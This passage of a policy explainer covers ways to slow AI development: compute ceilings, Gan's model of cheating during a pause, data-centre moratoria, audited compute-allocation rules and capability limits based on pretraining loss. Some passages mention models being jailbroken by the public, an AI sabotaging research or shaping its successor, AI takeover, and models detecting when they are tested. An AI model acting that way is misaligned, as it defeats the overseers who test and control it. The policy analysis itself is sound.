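A fixed ceiling is simple because there is one number, and anyone who exceeds it has broken the rule. A cap that rises on a published schedule is nearly as clear, because inspectors can look up the number for any date. Governments would have to negotiate the schedule only once.

Caps that rise only when conditions are met are harder to run, since each increase is worth a great deal to the companies waiting for it. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the letter of a condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that opponents of AI might work just as hard to keep the cap in place. Calero suggests a compromise in which a central body plans in advance how the cap will change, and the plan takes effect unless someone overrides it. Slow decisions would then do less harm, but companies would still have a reason to lobby for overrides.

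The main argument for letting the limit rise is that people learn more from models close to the dangerous level than from much weaker ones. Because nobody knows in advance where that level is, a government may freeze development too early and spend the whole pause studying models from which it can learn little. Even a well-timed freeze brings diminishing returns after a while. Calero therefore prefers to let capability rise slowly through the critical period, but accepts that a full pause could be right if harm is likely to come abruptly, without useful warning signs, or if the necessary preparation takes very long.

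This argument supports gradual growth in capability, which a fixed ceiling on compute already permits. In the worked example, the best model under the ceiling each year matches one that would have needed six times as much compute the year before. Raising the ceiling too would add to that growth, so it would make sense mainly if methods improved slowly. Recent evidence suggests they are improving quickly. In remarks carried by 凤凰网 in December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms. He added that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

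### How a limit ends

A fixed ceiling delays the bargaining until someone wants to remove it. Finke examined how eight earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, can end. None defines a success condition that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. Any party to the Washington Naval Treaty could end it after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without a reason, and Japan eventually did so.

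Finke proposes raising the compute limit for AI in steps, each time the parties meet a "relaxation condition". A good condition would reflect the true level of risk, be easy to verify, leave countries some freedom and have worked before. No candidate does well on all four. An expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Evidence of better preparation, such as progress in safety research, reflects the risk most closely but has little precedent. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

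Specific technical conditions can also be misleading. Finke considers requiring a capable model that produces no harmful output when skilled testers attack it. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Because nobody can yet write a reliable condition, Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to accept the conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months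 because the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the other countries would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

The weak point is that the limit lapses all at once after five years if the parties accept neither the conditions nor an extension. At the growth rates in the worked example, the chip stock would by then be 243 times as large as at the start.

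### Gan's clock

Growing compute can also undermine a limit while still in force by making cheating faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop capabilities research but continue safety research and keep adding chips.

In a simplified version of the model, the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*. Here *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stands still, the follower catches up after

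*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

The follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader, so Gan assumes that it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. In the full model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that begins later in the pause therefore has a larger *a* and catches up sooner, even though the initial gap is the same.

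| Month of the pause when cheating begins | Months until the follower catches up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating, less monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9.

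That date depends on the values that Gan assigns to each outcome. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they would split equally in a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and cheating while the rival keeps pausing is worth 3.2.

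If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* per month, they will discover it within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that they catch within the window ends up in an open race, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once *mw* reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most 0.056. These two conditions require a window of at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. Gan also assumes a planned pause of 36 months, no delay in restarting after a discovery, and a fixed window of 12 months for answering a secret advance by the leader.

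How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on these inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation would never begin. Cooperation would end earlier, in month 10.9, with either a two-month delay in restarting or compute that doubles every three months. If both countries also verified that they were doing the same safety research, cooperation could last until month 25.5.

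Gan does not present 18.9 months as a forecast, and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Deterrence in the model is also weak protection. To deter cheating at the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time, so an attempt would still succeed about two times in three. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in Gan's calibration a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

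The window shrinks because compute grows during the pause, so the shrinking depends less on these values. Raising a cap on training runs would not prevent it, since both countries would still be adding chips. A cap on each country's total compute would slow the shrinking, and if compute did not grow, the window would not shrink.

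## What would limits on chip production and data centres do?

Governments could stop compute from growing by limiting how many AI chips factories make or how many data centres companies build to house them. These limits would apply to all AI computing, so a company couldn't avoid them by relabelling research as customer service, but they would affect ordinary users as well as frontier training. They would take a long time to affect either.

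Limits on chip production and data centres would apply to everyone, whereas export controls aimed at a single rival, such as the American controls on China, mainly change who gets the chips.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A chip factory, or fab, builds up dozens of patterned layers on each wafer over several months. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors. Samsung and Intel also have EUV fabs, while China's SMIC makes processors for Huawei with older lithography machines.

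Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base that carries signals between them. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which needs a grid connection or its own power plant.

| Step | Main suppliers | How soon a limit would reduce new computing capacity |
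|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML | Years, because fabs keep the machines they have |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | Three with EUV machines, plus SMIC | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC for most AI chips, and a few others | Weeks to months |
| Data centres | Dozens of large operators | One to two years, if projects already under way continue |
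| Power | Hundreds of utilities; three main makers of large gas turbines | Often years |

The best chokepoints are at the top of the table. Barnett argues that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, because so few facilities are involved. A fab costs billions of dollars and is impossible to hide, whereas a researcher can develop a better training method on a few rented machines and email it abroad. Barnett also thinks a way to make chips without giant fabs is unlikely to emerge soon, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. But this advantage depends on the industry staying concentrated, and China is trying to develop every step of chip production itself.

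### The chips that already exist

If chip production stopped completely, existing chips would keep running. 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025 and had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the stock is now around 50 million. If all of it were used this way, it could support 500 such runs at once, or about 6,300 in a year. A hundredth of the stock could complete a run every six days on average.

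The largest training run could also keep growing for a while. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents and used 100,000 for its last model could use ten times as much computation for the next one in the same 29 days by taking the other 900,000 away from experiments and customers.

If a tenth of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be left after about six and a half years. Better methods would more than make up for the loss. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the surviving chips could do 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 times as much after one year as the whole stock could at the start. Efficiency might rise more slowly if researchers had no new chips for experiments, but the yearly gain would have to fall below about 1.1-fold before the stock could do less than it did the year before.

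### Production quotas and equipment limits

A supply limit prevents growth in the stock, so its effect depends on how fast the stock would otherwise have grown. Suppose it triples every year. Two-thirds of today's chips are then less than a year old, and a quota that held production at last year's level would add the same number again each year. Leaving out failures, the stock would develop as follows:

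| Rule | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 times today's stock | 9 times | 27 times |
| Production held at last year's level | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 3 times |
| No production | Same as today's | Same | Same |

After three years, a quota that closes no factory would leave the world with a ninth of the chips it would otherwise have. After one year, the world would still have more than half. A quota would therefore do little to slow AI within months, but a government that expects to need a slowdown in three years would gain a great deal by imposing the quota now.

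The quota would have to limit total performance. If it limited the number of chips, manufacturers could make faster ones, and if it limited the number of wafers, they could fit more computing onto each. It would also need to define an AI chip, and designers would work around the definition. After the United States restricted sales of fast chips to China in 2022, Nvidia released a version of its A100 with a slower connection between chips, which put it just under the limit. Including weaker chips in the quota would close this loophole, but the quota would then also cover the chips in many gaming computers.

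Limits on chipmaking equipment would take longer to work. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines tomorrow, fabs would keep using the ones they have, and the loss would mainly affect fabs that have not opened yet. Since a new fab takes four or five years to build, most of the effect would come late in the decade. A ban on spare parts and servicing would work sooner, because the machines need constant maintenance. But either measure would also reduce production of phone and laptop processors, which the same machines make. Calero left chip factories out of his scheme because of this kind of collateral damage.

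Few governments would have to act. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together restrict almost all advanced chip production outside China. China would have to agree to limit its own production, or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would gain the customers that TSMC had to turn away. SMIC has already produced fairly advanced processors without EUV machines, so an equipment limit that covered only EUV would not fully constrain it. During long negotiations, countries that expected a limit could stockpile chips. Barnett raises this possibility for any future prohibition on advanced AI.

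Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on the same concentrated supply chain for a different purpose. Governments would track new chips from the factory so that none escape monitoring, which would give them a point of control at production even if the number of chips keeps rising.

### Moratoria on data centres

Most of the supply limits that American politicians have proposed or adopted apply to construction. The broadest is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate on 25 March and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including projects already under way. The ban would cover any site used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or racks that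 can draw at least 20 kilowatts each, whatever the owner says it is for. Connected sites under common control would count as one, so a company could not evade the ban by splitting a campus into smaller sites.

The moratorium would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented job losses due to AI, shared the wealth from AI with the public and kept new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, among other things. One of those laws would also have to state that it ends the moratorium. These conditions are far harder to meet than a safety test, and some have nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous.

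*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. The bill would not stop training runs in existing data centres. It would slow training by banning upgrades and, a year or more later, through the lack of capacity from data centres that were not built. Without the ban on upgrades, operators could keep adding compute by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt.

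In July the bill had little support in Congress, as Siegel and Portuondo reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, a group of current and incoming House members called for its passage. Some of their arguments concerned more immediate problems than the extinction risk the bill warns about. Chellie Pingree of Maine, for example, complained about energy prices, the strain on the grid, and dirty air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

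States have acted on similar local concerns. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused certain state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes studying their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). The order doesn't affect local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete (MeriTalk SLG, *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*). It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including certain university facilities. In June, the legislature had passed a stricter one-year moratorium that starts at 20 megawatts (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center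 moratorium*, 2026), but Hochul had not yet decided on that bill in early September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

Thresholds in megawatts are easy to check, but sites below them can still do a lot of training. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. A new 49-megawatt site, just under New York's limit, could hold 35,000 H100s and complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about twelve weeks. A 20-megawatt site would need nearly seven months.

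Texas paused environmental permits for data centres for only about two months. In September, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's environmental regulator to stop approving them until the state had audited data centres' energy and water use (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The regulator said it was complying (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). By 18 November it was reviewing permits again (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed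 it (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

Towns and counties have been much more active, adopting more than 300 data centre bans and moratoria by June 2026, most of them that year (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Voters have backed tighter controls in 46 of 47 local ballots this year (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The stated reasons are nearly always power, water, noise and land. Memphis adopted a 135-day pause after its council split 6–6 on an 18-month one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027.

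So far, the local measures have delayed very little computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each planned project and found that moratoria would probably delay three. These account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The count excludes the Texas permit pause. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, enough to power about 27 million H100s. Most moratoria cover the wrong site or permit, or come at the wrong time. For instance, Boise's new ban on "mega data centers" took effect when the city had no applications for one.

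Even better-aimed measures would be slow to take effect. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so construction that already had permits could continue for more than a year after a pause on new ones. Some of the projects that the pause did stop might have been late anyway. In February, Sightline Climate, a data company, found that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction.

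### Where the computing would go

A company that cannot build in one county can try the next. This is especially easy for a training cluster, which can run wherever there is enough power, whereas some customer services work better near their users. Local and state moratoria are therefore more likely to change where frontier training happens than how much of it there is, unless so many places adopt them that suitable sites run out. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said she was acting in the absence of a statewide moratorium.

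A national moratorium would push construction abroad. To address this, the Senate bill would prohibit exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today, so the rule would cover nearly every foreign customer. Companies could not install new American chips at home or sell them abroad, so the moratorium and export ban together would work much like a production limit. However, most of these chips come from Taiwan, which makes the ban harder to enforce. The bill covers re-exports between foreign countries, but enforcing that would depend on how far American law reaches and whether Taiwan cooperates. The bill would not restrict Huawei's chips.

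If construction stopped while factories kept working, unused chips would pile up in warehouses and add to the overhang.

### Customers and the existing stock

Supply limits affect all uses of computing power, whether a training run or a hospital's transcription service. When demand grows and the number of chips doesn't, prices rise or companies ration access, and the customers who can pay least lose out first. Developers then decide how much to cut training. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, capabilities research uses 64% of a company's compute and customers use 19%. If customers' use tripled and the company took all the extra compute from capabilities research, that research would fall to 26%. A company that cared more about beating its rivals could keep research at 64% and turn the new customers away. The limit would then hurt the public while barely slowing frontier development.

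A government could prevent this by deciding how companies use the capacity they already have. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could, with almost no preparation, require its companies to slow frontier development. In the simplest version, companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. This would affect training within days instead of years and keep existing services running, but inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing, which a production quota does not require.

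Switching the chips off is easier to verify. Barnett describes this as a last resort for countries that do not trust any subtler form of monitoring. They would power down or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so the inspectors would have few places to visit. However, everyone who depended on those chips would lose access to them.

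## Can AI be slowed by limiting what companies do with their compute?

A compute allocation rule would let a company keep all its chips and buy more, but would limit the share of its compute that may go into making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Unlike a training ceiling, such a rule would cover the experiments that lead up to a big training run, but somebody would have to decide what each computing job was for.

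AI companies use a lot of compute for research, which limits could take away. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that most of that money paid for research and development, and less than a third for serving customers.

### Why research compute is an attractive target

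AI agents run on chips, so as they do more of the research, a cap on compute limits research labour as well as experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that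 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

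METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

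Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, and Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each. A separate copy of Claude graded that contribution, so the figures depend on the model's assessment of its own role.

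### Serving customers only

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for the United States would let companies use their chips only to serve outside customers. Nobody could train a new frontier model, so the rule would amount to a pause.

The rule would allow no research, so an auditor would not have to judge whether a research project was dangerous. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim about compute that technology could prove. That proof would not be enough here, because a company's own coding agents run as inference too. The auditor would also have to confirm that the customers were real.

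The AI Futures Project expects some progress to continue under the rule. Companies might generate and stockpile large amounts of training data before it took effect, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The project sees the rule as a stopgap until the government can enforce a policy that lets training resume. The project would skip this step if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

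### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

In the longer-term version, a company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. It could use the remaining 5% as it liked, including on capabilities. For Anthropic, this would more than double the share that goes to customers.

A company might try to use its customer compute to advance its research, either by training on customers' conversations or by selling access to another firm that generates training data with its models and sells it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on any data they retain from serving customers. It thinks whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the compute shares if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

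The safety share is harder to police because most research probably serves both safety and capabilities. A better way of finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, for instance, can help researchers both supervise the model and train a more capable one. The company also knows far more about its project than a regulator does, and has an incentive to call the project safety work.

The project would have auditors check whether the company has published the work. A company would gain little by using its safety compute to find a better training method if its competitors got the method too, and outsiders could spot blatant violations in the published code. However, any capability research that a company did publish would still speed up everyone else, including developers in other countries.

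Publication could also make the safety work less useful, because researchers learn most from experiments on the newest models and production code, which a company would not want to reveal. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability.

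When the AI Futures Project modelled the 70% and 25% minimums, it assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It found that most of the time gained by a constant percentage would come while AI is still relatively weak. The project would rather gain that time later, when haste is riskier and more capable AI could help more with safety, so it would adjust the minimums according to tests of what the models can do.

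### Only models at least nine months old

As an alternative to the minimum shares, the AI Futures Project suggests letting a company use a model to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could still train and sell newer models, so the public would often have a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The delay would also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends.

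In August 2026, the rule would have limited Anthropic's researchers to models from November 2025 or earlier. According to the company's figures, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, when the company could already use newer models. The rule might therefore have prevented most of the AI-led research in August, though some of the increase since February probably came from people learning to use the models better.

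The faster AI improves, the greater the effect of a nine-month delay. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, a nine-month-old model is now as far behind as an eighteen-month-old one used to be. In the project's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than the minimum shares do while AI is relatively weak, and slower progress once AI is more capable. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may find the rule easier to accept, because if they are right, it will change little.

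Auditors would have to decide whether a model was assisting AI research or doing something else, such as ordinary programming. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### Larsen and Dean's audited disclosures

All these rules depend on knowing how a company uses its chips. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed a way to find out, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, and combined it with a cap on research.

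First, the company records every job in a database. The entry for a research job lists the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and datasets. It also links to any agent that started the job and any further jobs that followed from it. The entry for an inference job records the model, the customer's or employee's access key, the amount of text processed, and whether any of the output went into training.

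Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and the internal inference that supports them. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, for example because new racks are not yet running.

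It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them to documents in which false statements carry serious penalties, such as financial reports.

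Their example shows a company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 2% and 1% are customer compute that also produces training data. Larsen and Dean count it towards capabilities, which brings those totals to 66% and 20%.

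Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress as AI improves itself) by roughly a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

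A calculation much simpler than the AI Futures Project's forecasting model shows roughly how much a cap might matter. A July note by METR (2026) guesses that if AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, overall progress would only double, because research also needs compute. One formula that fits this guess is

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Reducing the capabilities share from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If the cut affected only experiments, research would run at about half its former speed. If AI also did all the labour, and the company cut the compute for that labour by the same factor, research would run at less than a quarter of its former speed. The cap becomes more effective as AI takes over more of the research. Both figures assume that the company's total compute stays the same.

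### The shares that Anthropic has published

Anthropic has already disclosed something similar, though much less complete. In September 2026, it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI-led research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. IT之家 reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share is also about 6% (4% out of 68%).

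Like Larsen and Dean, Anthropic did not count work that improves both capability and safety as safety research. It also left out its misuse classifiers. Anthropic pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so a small share of compute does not necessarily mean little effort. News reports disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the safety share within AI-driven research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used for AI-driven work.

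These are shares of research compute, so they could not be used to check whether Anthropic was obeying a 15% cap on its total compute. They also cover only one week, and no outsider has verified them, although the company plans to bring in independent evaluators. Still, Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible means of pacing it. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) had also listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

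### A small share of a growing total

A percentage cap does not stop research compute from growing. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, spends 64 on capabilities research, and triples its total every year. A 15% cap takes effect today:

| Months later | Total compute | Research without a cap | Research at 15% | Share that would hold research at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15% |
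| 12 | 300 | 192 | 45 | 5% |
| 16 | 433 | 277 | 65 | 3.5% |
| 24 | 900 | 576 | 135 | 1.7% |

After about 16 months, the company has as much research compute as it had before the cap. That is much less than it would have had without the cap, but its researchers can also use any better methods and models they have developed in the meantime. From then on, research compute triples every year, the same rate as without the cap, but stays about 16 months behind.

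Tripling is a realistic assumption. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. At fourfold growth, the company would be back at its old level in under 13 months. The cap could even help pay for this growth, because a company that moves chips from research to customers may earn more and buy more chips. But Epoch AI expects growth at the leading companies to slow once they use a much larger share of the world's supply.

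A government could fix the problem by capping research at an absolute amount of compute, or by lowering the permitted share every year. If the company's compute tripled every year, the share would have to fall by two-thirds a year, to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two. The company would have to find customers for nearly all its new chips or leave them idle, which would add to the overhang.

### Ways to hide research

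Larsen and Dean do not consider their basic procedure robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge. Companies could also follow the rule as written but defeat its purpose, most easily by mislabelling capabilities research or moving it elsewhere.

Mislabelling is easy because the boundary between capabilities research and other research is vague. Larsen and Dean reply that the exact definition matters little as long as nothing in the permitted category helps capabilities much, so they count mixed projects as capabilities research. The random sample gives some further protection, though someone would still have to notice that a sampled project's description was false. If a forbidden project took up 10% of the compute that the company reported as non-capabilities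 research, 30 random draws weighted by compute would have about a 96% chance of including it. A project that took up 2% would have only a 45% chance of appearing in a given report, but would almost certainly appear in at least one report within a few months.

A company could also do research on chips that its disclosure does not cover, by renting them through a partner or buying data that a supplier had used compute to generate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half, which leaves plenty of compute that could be used this way. Larsen and Dean would have each company state explicitly that it does no research on undisclosed chips. An executive who signed that statement would have a strong reason to check that it was true, but the auditor would still examine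 mainly the company's own records.

Customer traffic is a problem because the same computing can serve a customer and produce training data. Larsen and Dean would count that computing towards capabilities if the company trains on the data, whereas the AI Futures Project would forbid such training. Either rule requires auditors to trace where the training data came from. Auditors would also struggle to spot fake customers whose contracts bar the company from keeping transcripts, because there would be no text to read.

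Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities. In the tripling example, its research would then return to its old level after about 12 months instead of 16. The same error would matter more under the AI Futures Project's minimums, which leave 5% for capabilities, because hiding another 6% would more than double the company's research.

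## Can a limit be set on capability itself?

Rules on training runs, chips and research compute limit what goes into a model, so they weaken as methods improve. A limit on capability would not weaken in this way, because a developer with a better method would reach the same limit with less compute. But someone would have to measure capability, and the three candidate measures (how well a model predicts text, its combined score on many tests, and an expert estimate of the danger) can give quite different results.

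### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining loss measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that really did come next, usually in text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 50% after "I really", and "chocolate" 40% after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

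(−ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) / 3 = (2.30 + 0.69 + 0.92) / 3 = 1.30

A better model that gave "chocolate" 80% would have a loss of 1.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". The first model's perplexity was 3.7, which means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens.

Predicting text well can take a lot of knowledge and reasoning. To predict the last line of a proof, for example, it helps to follow the proof. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that progress on prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and he published the company's figures with the argument. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began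 to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and could then continue to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

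He singles out the range from 0.68 to 0.70. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects models in that range to have further transformative capabilities. He does not know which ones, and today's tests may not cover them. He also expects the main methods of checking models' behaviour to keep getting less reliable, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

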